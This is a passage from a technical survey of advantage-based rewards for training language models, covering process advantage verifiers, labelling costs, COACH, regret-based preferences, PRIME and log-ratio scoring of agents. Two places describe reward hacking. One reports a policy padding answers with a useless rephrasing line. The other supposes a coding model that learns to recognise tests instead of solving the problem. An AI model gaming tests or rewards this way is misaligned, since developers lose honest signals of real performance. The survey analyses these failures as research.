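| 8 | 0.07 | 0.26 | less than 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

The best K depends on the problem's difficulty, and on the easy problem any K above 1 weakens the signal. A K that suits the start of training may become too large once the base policy has improved. If the base policy never succeeds, Q is 0 for every K.

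This prover needs no extra model or sampling, because the formula converts a network's prediction of $Q^\pi$ into the best-of-K value. The formula rises with Q, so the prover always ranks the possible next lines in the same order as the base policy. But it changes the size of the differences between their values, which gives more weight to steps on problems that the base policy rarely solves.

A separate model used as the prover could rank the lines differently. Setlur and colleagues' main theorem covers both cases. For one small update with learning rate η, the base policy's average chance of success improves by at least a constant times

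$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover's advantages differ widely among the lines that the base policy might write. The second term is positive when the same lines tend to help both the prover and the base policy, and negative when lines that help one tend to hurt the other. A good prover's advantages therefore have to differ among the base policy's lines without ranking them too differently from the base policy's own advantages. The theorem assumes exact values and a separate adjustable probability for every possible line in every state, so it can guide the choice of prover but does not guarantee results for a trained network.

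The formula doesn't include the prover's own success rate, and a weak prover can improve a stronger base policy if its failures depend on the quality of the steps it is given. Imitating a better model, by contrast, usually limits the student to the teacher's level.

Setlur and colleagues also tested the idea on a toy problem. A small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols, with a reward only for the complete sequence. With a suitable prover, training reached 100% success in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong didn't help.

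### Results on Gemma in 2024

The main experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Beam search with PAVs was 8 to 10 points more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing the one that an outcome reward model scored highest. The abstract of Setlur and colleagues' 2025 version gives a compute saving of 1.5 to 5 times, but the text of the 2024 version gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest.

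The choice of prover mattered roughly as the theory predicts. For the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover was better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover at every search size. Among the three models tested as provers, the 9B model was best for the 2B model, and the 27B model was best for the 9B model. For the 27B model, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on their own correct solutions. PAV rewards then raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model, over 7 points more than training with outcome rewards. The 2B model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations. The original 2B model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy surpassed it early in training.

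Training with PAVs also preserved more variety in the model's solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2B model was over 7 points more likely to find a correct answer after training with PAVs than after outcome-only training. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards lower the probability of every line in a failed solution, but a PAV can still reward lines that would have been useful in another attempt.

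Training failed badly when Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its Q-value. The policy learned to begin every answer with a statement that it would rephrase the problem. A strong prover is very likely to succeed after such a statement, so the statement gets a high Q-value even though it achieves nothing and its advantage is close to zero. In the four examples they print, the model writes the rest of its working as a run-on passage in capital letters and gets only one answer right.

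In theory, Q and advantage should give the same update if each line receives only its own score and training covers every possible line. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to Q's noisier updates when training uses only a sample of lines. If rewards are summed over a solution, Q causes a deeper problem, because each extra harmless line earns another high score. Advantages add up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success, however many lines there are, so they are a form of potential-based shaping. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that rewarding any policy's advantages leaves the best policy unchanged. It also constructs a task in which rewarding Q favours a policy whose expected return is at least 1/3 below the best.

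### The cost of the labels

The sixfold saving is in training iterations and excludes the work of labelling. Labelling 300,000 partial solutions with 20 completions each requires about 6 million completions. The reinforcement-learning run for the 2B model had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions if each item in a batch is one solution. Labelling therefore probably required far more text than the reinforcement learning did, although completions of partial solutions are shorter than full solutions and the same PAV can be used in several runs.

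Setlur and colleagues studied how to allocate a fixed labelling budget. When the budget is small, sampling many different seed solutions with few completions from each point works better. With a larger budget, more completions per point help more, because they reduce the noise in each label. They also got better results by looking for the "first pit", the first line in a failed solution after which no completion succeeds. They started from a point with a good chance of success, found the pit, and labelled the lines leading up to it. This concentrated the sampling where the chance of success disappears, and it helped most when there were few seed solutions.

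Later work still required a lot of computation. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors to label solutions to 40,000 problems, with 16 completions after each step. It took this long even though the model had been taught to divide its solutions into coherent chunks instead of splitting at blank lines, which reduced the number of steps by about a third. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used up to 128 completions per step on hard problems, where success is too rare for a small sample to be informative.

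### Later comparisons with absolute labels

*StepWiser* and *GenPRM* both train models to judge reasoning steps, using yes-or-no labels derived from success rates. Their absolute label marks a step as good if at least one completion from it succeeds. This does not distinguish a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Relative labels compare the chance of success before and after the step.

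Xiong and colleagues tested one label based on Setlur and colleagues' effective reward and another based on the ratio of the two chances. The results below are for ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first incorrect step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. The simpler judges are trained on fixed examples and give only a verdict, while the others are trained with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning first.

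| Judge | Absolute label | Effective reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, verdict only | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B, with reasoning | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 7B, verdict only | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, with reasoning | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |

The effective reward clearly beats the absolute label only with the strongest judge. With the other three, neither leads by more than 2 points, and changing the type of judge matters much more than changing the label.

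The lead of relative labels also shrinks when the judge helps a model solve problems. Xiong and colleagues had their 7B policy write one chunk at a time and try again, up to five times, whenever the judge rejected a chunk. Average accuracy on two sets of maths problems rose from 57.4% without a judge to 61.9% with absolute labels, 63.2% with the effective reward and 63.3% with the ratio. Relative labels still look better than absolute ones, but by about 1.4 points instead of 8.

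Zhao and colleagues found a smaller difference on ProcessBench. Their 7B model scored 73.2 with absolute labels, 74.1 to 74.3 with labels based on the change in success rate, and 75.2 with the best ratio-based labels, which accepted any step that kept at least 80% of the previous success rate. When the labels accepted only steps that kept or raised the success rate, the score fell to 72.3, below the score with absolute labels.

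Sampling noise probably explains much of that drop. A correct but routine line leaves the true chance unchanged, so the estimated ratio falls below 1 about half the time, and a strict rule then labels the line as bad. The successful labels are therefore more tolerant, and one of the difference labels even accepted steps that lowered the estimated chance by 0.5. These labels identify steps that do serious damage, which suits a benchmark about errors, but they test less directly whether rewarding progress is useful. Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward shouldn't measure correctness, since a model may need repetitive or even incorrect lines to reach an answer.

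Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) provide a closer comparison with PAVs in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They labelled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways and trained the same 4B network on each set of labels. Their method, CPMI, samples no completions. It measures how much a step raises the log-probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, then subtracts the average rise for several plausible wrong answers. Without this subtraction, the trained model was worse than chance at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. A mixed version uses ordinary Monte Carlo labels for the first step and CPMI for the rest.

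| Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Text generated for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimate of Q | 27.7 | 38.8 | 1.00 |
| PAV effective reward | 36.6 | 49.6 | 2.38 |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 58.8 | 0.02 |
| Mixed | 36.8 | 60.7 | 0.18 |

PRMBench tests a wider range of faults in reasoning, including inconsistent and redundant steps. The last column is relative to plain Monte Carlo labels.

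The PAV labels were clearly better than plain Monte Carlo labels on both benchmarks, which supports the original argument for measuring progress. But on the maths portion of ProcessBench, the two were equally good at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones (0.757 for PAV and 0.759 for Monte Carlo, where 0.5 is chance). CPMI was slightly worse than PAV on ProcessBench and much better on PRMBench, and it required less than a hundredth as much generated text. If that holds up on other tasks, it would be hard to justify sampling completions for labelling on this scale.

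The comparison has limits. Lee, Hong and Lee built the PAV labels themselves, with a single 1.5B prover and four completions per step instead of the 20 that Setlur and colleagues used. They tested the models only as judges and for choosing among finished solutions. They left reinforcement learning, the subject of the strongest claims for PAVs, to future work.

### When the base policy never succeeds

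Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested PAV-style rewards in reinforcement learning, using their own implementation because no official code was available. A 1.5B language model had to find a path through a graph in which several branches lead out from a centre. On a small graph, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, it learned to solve the task with both PAV-style rewards and outcome-only training. On a graph with ten branches of length ten, where it initially never succeeded, it did not start learning with either method.

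Advantages computed from the base policy's own success rate are all zero, because its chance of success is zero at every step. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore trained two separate provers, which solved 65% and 85% of the large graphs. With these provers, about 50% to 60% of steps had nonzero advantages, but the policy still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers disagreed too much with the base policy, which is the second danger in Setlur and colleagues' theorem.

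The provers may also have been too strong, because the experiment used a best-of-4 version of each. If the 65% prover had the same chance on every graph, four tries would succeed 98% of the time, and the other prover would almost never fail. Many of the nonzero advantages could then have been small or the result of sampling noise. In either case, the experiment shows that it is hard to choose a prover for a task the base policy can't do at all. Adding moderately easier graphs to the training data solved the problem with outcome rewards alone, without sampling the completions that had made each iteration about five times slower.

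### Counting all the compute

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, examined whether scoring individual steps is worth the extra text that must be sampled to do it. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples several solutions to a problem and gives every part of a solution the same credit, based on how that solution's result compares with the others'. They added step scores by stopping each solution at five points and sampling four completions from each point. These completions made up 91% of the text generated in training.

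On a 1.5B model, training with step scores beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. With the same amount of generated text, however, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates and the step-score method only 50, and the step-score method finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, the gap narrowed to 7.8 points because generating text takes less time than training on it. Using one completion at each point reduced the deficit to 6.8 points for equal generated text and 2.2 points for equal training time. None of the four kinds of step reward tested beat ordinary GRPO at equal training time.

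These completions came from the policy under training, with no separate prover. Setlur and colleagues argue that such scores can make updates less noisy but can't change their average direction, so a small lead per update is about what one would expect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against sampling fresh completions throughout training, but weaker evidence against a PAV with a well-chosen prover. A PAV uses samples collected in advance, then scores each line with one prediction. The 2024 experiments didn't count the sampling needed for labelling, so whether a PAV would still have an advantage with it included is an open question.

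Singh and colleagues improved accuracy with less compute by training mostly on problems where they predicted the policy had about a one-half chance of success. At equal amounts of generated text, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on a 0.6B model and 0.8 points on the 1.5B model. Selecting problems this way resembles choosing a prover of intermediate strength, because in both cases the training signal disappears when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. All these models are small, and the balance could differ for models that write much longer solutions.

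### Problems without an answer key

Every method in these comparisons needs known correct answers to label its training data. Setlur and colleagues check each completion against the correct answer, and CPMI uses the answer to calculate a probability. The trained model can then score steps without an answer key, but training it requires a large set of problems with short answers that a program can check. An essay or an experimental design has no such answer, and a proof may need a judge for every completion.

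A completion can reach the answer in the answer key even after a mistaken step. Zhao and colleagues found that many steps with some successful completions were incorrect. They had another language model check the steps, partly by writing and running code, and discarded every solution where its judgments differed from the labels from sampled completions, which removed about 51% of the data.

Where answers are easy to check, developers can train on the final result instead of scoring each step. *Stop Summation* (2025) notes that process rewards take more resources to obtain than checkable outcomes, and that dense rewards have had limited success in reinforcement learning for advanced reasoning, although they are useful for choosing among solutions after training. This weakens the case for PAVs, because the tasks on which their labels are easiest to produce are also the ones where outcome rewards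 work well.

In formal mathematics, step feedback doesn't require sampling, because Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can check each step automatically. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines this feedback with the outcome of the whole proof. A 7B model trained on both solved 56.3% of the problems in one test set and 17.6% in another, compared with 55.3% and 16.8% when trained on outcome rewards alone. Both gains are small, and the second is no larger than the variation reported for outcome-only training on that test set. When trained on step feedback alone, the model stopped improving too early. A valid step also may not bring the proof closer to completion, so this feedback doesn't measure progress the way a PAV does.

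For tasks that lack both answers and a formal checker, a general-purpose language model can judge the steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies this to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The agent proposes several actions at each step, and the verifier helps select one. Using nine proposals instead of one raised the success rate by 7 points on TauBench, to 55.7%, and by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, to 54.3%. A random choice among the nine would do no better on average than a single proposal, so the gain must come from the verifier's choices. However, the verifier's scores are based on the model's own judgement rather than a count of successful completions.

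## Getting advantages from preferences or from a trained policy

Verifiers trained on sampled completions may need millions of them before they can score a line. Some advantages may already be available from human preferences or a trained policy. When people praise an action or choose between two attempts, they may be judging how good the actions were, which is close to what an advantage measures. Reinforcement learning also changes how probable each action is, and that change can serve as the action's score.

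### Praise that depends on past behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, but the researchers had scripted the dog's moves. For the first two episodes, the dog crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third, it took the detour for every group, so all the workers rated the same first step.

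| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the step | Sign of the exact advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | Positive |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | Zero |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | Negative |

An advantage compares an action with what the learner usually does, so the same action can earn praise or criticism. For example, a detour is better than usual for a badly behaved dog but worse than usual for a well-behaved one. A reward function that gives each action in a state a fixed number can't produce both judgments.

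The workers' ratings don't match advantages exactly. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again is no better or worse than its own average, so the advantage is zero. Workers still gave that step the lowest rating, probably because they were also comparing it with the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It puts the trainer's feedback f where a policy-gradient update would normally have an advantage estimate:

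$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and η is the learning rate. If f equals the true advantage, training converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Training requires no separate reward or value model.

COACH was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. To allow for human reaction time, COACH applied each piece of feedback to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier, and it spread some of the credit over older actions. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With an earlier method, TAMER, it learned only the three simplest.

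TAMER treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward, which can cause it to unlearn good behaviour. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still, then only one for doing so in a similar scene. That reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so its estimate for staying still fell and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

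The robot results come from one trainer, who was a co-author, so they show mainly that the method can work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. But this kind of feedback is hard to reuse. A rating of +10 for the detour made sense when the dog performed badly, but a model trained on that rating would keep giving the detour a high reward after the dog had learned the best route.

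### Judging attempts by regret

Feedback often comes as a choice between two short recordings, or segments. Models of these preferences usually assume that people prefer the segment that collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people instead compare *regret*, which is how far the actions in each segment fell short of the best available ones.

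Suppose a robot is five moves from its goal and every move earns a reward of −1. In one segment it makes two moves toward the goal, and in another it makes two moves away. Both segments earn −2, so the usual model predicts no preference. After the first segment the goal is three moves away, so the robot can still reach it in five moves total. After the second the goal is seven moves away, which brings the total to nine. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and most people would presumably prefer the first segment.

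The regret of one action is the negative of its *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a)$, which is the advantage under the best possible policy. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The probability that someone prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{1}A^*(s,a)-\sum_{2}A^*(s,a)\Big)$$

where each sum covers the actions in one segment and σ turns the difference into a probability.

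Knox and colleagues cite their own 2022 study, in which the regret model fitted people's choices better than the reward model and learned from fewer comparisons. Later work, such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), builds on the regret model.

The dog experiment doesn't quite fit the regret model, because workers praised the detour when the dog had been behaving badly, and an optimal advantage is never positive. But praise isn't directly comparable to a choice between actions. When someone chooses between two actions in the same state, any shared baseline cancels out, so we can't tell from the choice whether the person had the learner's usual behaviour or the best behaviour in mind.

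### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

To learn a reward function from preferences, engineers usually train a network to score each action so that the segment people prefer has the higher total. If people judge segments by regret, the same training produces an estimate of the optimal advantage. The engineers then treat this estimate as a reward and run reinforcement learning to maximize its sum.

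If the optimal advantage is exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are best. The highest score in every state is 0, so no policy can total more than 0, and a policy that always takes a best action totals 0. This is equivalent to potential-based shaping of the true reward, with the optimal value as the potential. Reinforcement learning is still unnecessary, since picking the highest-scoring action in each state is already optimal.

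When an advantage estimate is learned from preferences between equally long segments, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data don't determine whether the best action scores 0, +0.1 or −0.1. Picking the highest-scoring action works in all three cases, but maximizing the sum of scores over an episode may not, because a positive constant can reward a policy for going round in circles and a negative one can reward it for ending the task early.

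Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with artificial preferences generated by the regret model. Performance differed in only 75 runs. Shifting the scores so that the best action in every state got exactly 0 removed the difference, but they advise against this in practice because it could change the best policy if people actually judge by reward. They had some success with instead including segments that continue after the task has ended, which moved the highest scores closer to 0 without fixing them there.

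The mistake is also harmless when each decision is scored on its own. When developers train chatbots on human preferences, the model usually writes a whole response and receives one score for it, and no later score counts. The best response is the highest-scoring one, whether the score is called a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if developers added up scores over a long conversation.

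*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without an intermediate score. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage $A^*$ is a constant times the logarithm of the best policy's probability for the action, so this logarithm can replace $A^*$ in the preference formula. On simulated manipulation tasks, the method matched reinforcement learning baselines while running 1.6 times faster, and with denser comparisons it beat them on five of six tasks.

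### Deriving an advantage from two policies

The same relationship works in reverse, so a trained policy's probabilities can supply advantages. Language-model developers often include a penalty that keeps the new policy π close to a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started. The policy then maximizes the expected sum of

$$r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

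where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\tilde Q(s,a)$ be the reward for an action plus the expected value of the next state, with all later penalties included. In each state, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\tilde Q(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

with the probabilities summing to 1. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

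where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\tilde Q(s,a)-\beta\log Z(s)$$

Substituting this into the sum being maximized cancels $\tilde Q$ and leaves β log Z(s), so β log Z(s) is the value of the state, $\tilde V(s)$. The right-hand side is therefore $\tilde Q-\tilde V$, the advantage in the problem with the penalty.

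Suppose a state has three possible actions and β is 0.1.

| Action | Reference probability | Trained probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ +0.11 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 × ln ⅓ ≈ −0.11 |

Action B is still the most probable, but A has the highest advantage because training raised its probability the most. These advantages average about +0.02 under the trained policy, instead of zero like ordinary advantages. This average equals the expected penalty in this state, because $\tilde V$ already has the penalty subtracted.

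*From r to Q* (2024) linked rewards to optimal Q-values for text, where steps are deterministic. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) shows that the advantage result also holds when an action's outcome is random, because $\tilde Q$ averages over the possible next states. The careless tug on the towel would therefore get the same score whether the cloth held or slipped.

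### PRIME trains a separate scoring model

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use log-ratios to score individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. Their method, PRIME, doesn't assume that the policy itself is optimal. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, so that the log-ratio for a whole answer predicts whether the answer is correct:

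$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\Big)$$

Each term in the sum scores one token, $y_t$, given the text before it. Training needs only labels for whether the final answer is correct, and the token scores come from splitting up the total. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of model, found that adding step labels did not improve it further.

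In PRIME, the policy, the scoring model and the reference start as copies of one model, so every token initially scores zero. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard, updates the scoring model on the answers to the remaining problems, and trains the policy on a combination of token scores and final results.

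Cui and colleagues started from a 7B model based on Qwen2.5-Math and tested it on seven maths and coding benchmarks. The table gives the scores for three of them and the average of all seven.

| Training | Steps | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LeetCode | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 3.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 28.8 |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
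| PRIME | 240 | 20.0 | 78.2 | 31.1 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 26.7 | 79.2 | 33.3 | 43.9 |

The fair comparison is at 240 steps, where PRIME leads by 4.1 points. Adding PRIME to three other reinforcement learning algorithms raised the average by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

PRIME takes much less compute than sampling completions from the middle of every solution. By the paper's own timings, a training step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds for outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it needed about half the time. Singh and colleagues' step rewards showed no such gain at equal training time.

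The scoring model has to keep learning. When Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 extra examples and froze it, its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones started high but fell as the policy changed. Models they updated during training became more accurate. Even with updates, the model trained in advance did worse than a fresh copy of the starting model, perhaps because the extra examples came from other language models.

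PRIME also adds up the scores of all later tokens when it assigns credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a rival method, PURE, that uses the lowest step score instead. This is meant to keep errors from accumulating and the policy from exploiting steps with wrongly high scores. PRIME's final results are better than those of outcome rewards alone, so these errors didn't cancel out its benefit here. But in runs that started directly from a base model, Cui and colleagues found that improvement levelled off after about 50 steps, and they suspect the cause was a loss of variety in the answers.

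### Scoring agents with models that already exist

Oh and colleagues score an agent's output without training a scoring model. They take a published model that has been through reinforcement learning and an earlier version of it, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and compute the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token the agent writes. They call this score the "progress advantage". It is attractive for agents that send emails or delete files, since nobody can undo such actions and try again from the same point.

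In one test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and one attempt was selected using the score. The benchmarks cover tool use (BFCLv4), online shopping (WebShop), office tasks (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-bench). The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. ThinkPRM-14B is a process reward model trained on mathematical reasoning.

| Choice of attempt | BFCLv4 | WebShop | AgentDojo | Airline | Average |
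|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the eight | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 54.7 |
| One attempt, always using the likeliest token | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 | 67.5 |

On average, the progress advantage closed more than half the gap between a random and a perfect choice. Most of the gain came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, the agent did as well or better with a single attempt that always used the most likely token. The smaller Gemma 4 model showed a similar pattern, with its average rising from 33.1% with a random choice to 38.8% with the progress advantage.

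The score can also predict whether an attempt succeeded. AUROC measures this as the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, the progress advantage averaged 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.67 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the same attempts, averaged 0.64 on airline tasks and 0.82 on retail tasks.

These figures are optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the thousands of token scores in an attempt and reported the best one for each setting. One way, for example, is to average the scores within each step and then take the lowest average. The airline test has only 50 tasks, of which one model solved six, so some combinations would look good by luck. With one combination fixed for each application, the progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods for choosing attempts,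 but it fell from first to second for predicting success, behind Claude. The researchers also used results from the same benchmarks to choose these fixed combinations.

A fairer comparison used the best of 25 combinations in each setting for every score. The log-ratio then had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the reference model's log-probability alone and 0.68 for the trained model's. The change made by training seems to add information, but much less than a comparison with chance (0.5) would suggest.

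### Is the trained policy near its optimum?

The derivation requires π to be the best policy for its reward and penalty. At the start of training, π equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero, even for actions with large true advantages. If training stops early, an action the policy has rarely tried may still score close to zero. Oh and colleagues assume near-optimality but acknowledge that this is hard to test on public models, whose developers rarely publish full training details.

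Any trained policy is optimal for *some* reward, so neither the formula nor good benchmark results prove the assumption. If the reward for each action were β log(π/π_ref), the penalty would cancel it exactly, and no other policy could do better. The log-ratio is therefore always an advantage in some problem. Only tests against real outcomes can show whether that problem is the one the engineer cares about.

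The choice of reference causes a more practical difficulty. Developers usually train a base model to imitate good answers before they begin reinforcement learning, and often publish only the base and final models. The available ratio then has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

Only the first part can be interpreted as an advantage. The second reflects what the model learned by imitation, such as the layout of a chatbot's reply, which may have little to do with progress.

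Oh and colleagues trained a 3B model themselves on two puzzle games to measure how much using the wrong reference hurts performance. For each of 64 starting positions, they used the score to choose among 128 attempts. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with deterministic moves, scoring against the true reference picked a successful attempt every time, while scoring against the base model improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time, the two references gave similar improvements and both fell well short of a perfect choice. A score that ignores luck would be expected to fall short there, since a well-played attempt can still fail. The Sokoban result is the best evidence for the method, although it doesn't show how near the policy was to its optimum.

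Many current training methods *clip* each update to limit how far it can move the policy, instead of using an explicit penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that their result covers these methods too, but this is less convincing. Their proof assumes that every probability stays within a small factor of its reference value. With a limit of 20%, an action with probability 0.10 could rise only to 0.12, so the change to 0.30 in the earlier example would be impossible. In practice, clipping usually limits the change from the policy's previous version, so hundreds of small updates can still move it far from the original reference. Even a policy that stays close to the reference doesn't necessarily have the exponential form that the derivation needs.

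### What the score inherits from a flawed reward

Even for an optimal policy, the log-ratio is an advantage under the reward used in training. Suppose a coding model was rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests, and learned to write code that recognizes those tests instead of solving the problem. If training raised the probability of this trick from 0.02 to 0.40, its score with β = 0.1 would be 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.30. A step towards actually solving the problem whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.30 would score 0.11. The score would favour the trick because the training reward did, so it is a poor way to catch failures that the reward encouraged.

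PRIME has a milder version of this problem. Its maths reward checks only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number counts as a correct example for the scoring model. Human preferences also pass on errors, because a person who doesn't know the best action can't judge regret accurately.

Computing the score with a different model may help. Gemma 4's log-ratios predicted the success of Qwen3.5-9B's airline attempts with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.72 from Qwen's own log-ratios. Gemma's scores might also not favor a trick that only Qwen had learned, but two models trained on similar rewards could easily have learned the same trick.

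## Improving a policy on recorded data

Once every recorded action has an advantage estimate, an engineer can retrain the policy on the same recordings, favouring actions with higher estimates. The policy makes no new attempts during retraining, which helps when attempts are slow or can break things. The estimates compare actions only with what an old policy usually did, which is enough to determine how much better a new policy will be.

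### Why advantages are enough

The split of an attempt's return into starting value, advantages and luck still works when the values and advantages belong to an old policy and a new policy makes the attempt. Over many attempts the luck averages out, which leaves

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

J is a policy's average return, and the average on the right covers attempts by the new policy. This equation is the *performance difference lemma*, from Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It means a new policy beats the old one by exactly the total advantage it collects, measured against the old policy's average. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the discounted case step by step. The proof works because each advantage is an expected reward plus the next state's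 value minus the current state's value, so the values in the middle of the sum cancel.

In the towel episode, the shaky policy starts with a 0.20 chance of success. If a new policy chooses actions whose advantages under the shaky policy add up to an average of 0.30 per attempt, it will succeed half the time. A policy that never takes an action with a negative advantage can't do worse than the shaky one.

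The difficulty is that the lemma adds up advantages in the states that the *new* policy reaches, while the recordings show the states that the old one reached. A faster way of flinging the towel may look good in the recordings but leave the cloth in positions that they rarely contain. Kakade and Langford therefore change the policy only partly. With probability α it follows the improved choices, and otherwise it acts as before. They prove that

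$$\text{gain}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the improved choices in states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest average gain or loss they cause in any single state. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and returns are rescaled to the same range, with γ = 0.9, $\mathbb{A}$ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1. A complete switch could make the policy much worse, while α = 0.005 guarantees a gain of about 0.0006. A step that small is impractical, but the example explains why methods for recorded data keep the new policy close to the old one.

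### From advantages to imitation weights

One way to keep it close is the penalty used in language-model training, with the old policy as the reference. In each state, the new policy then maximizes

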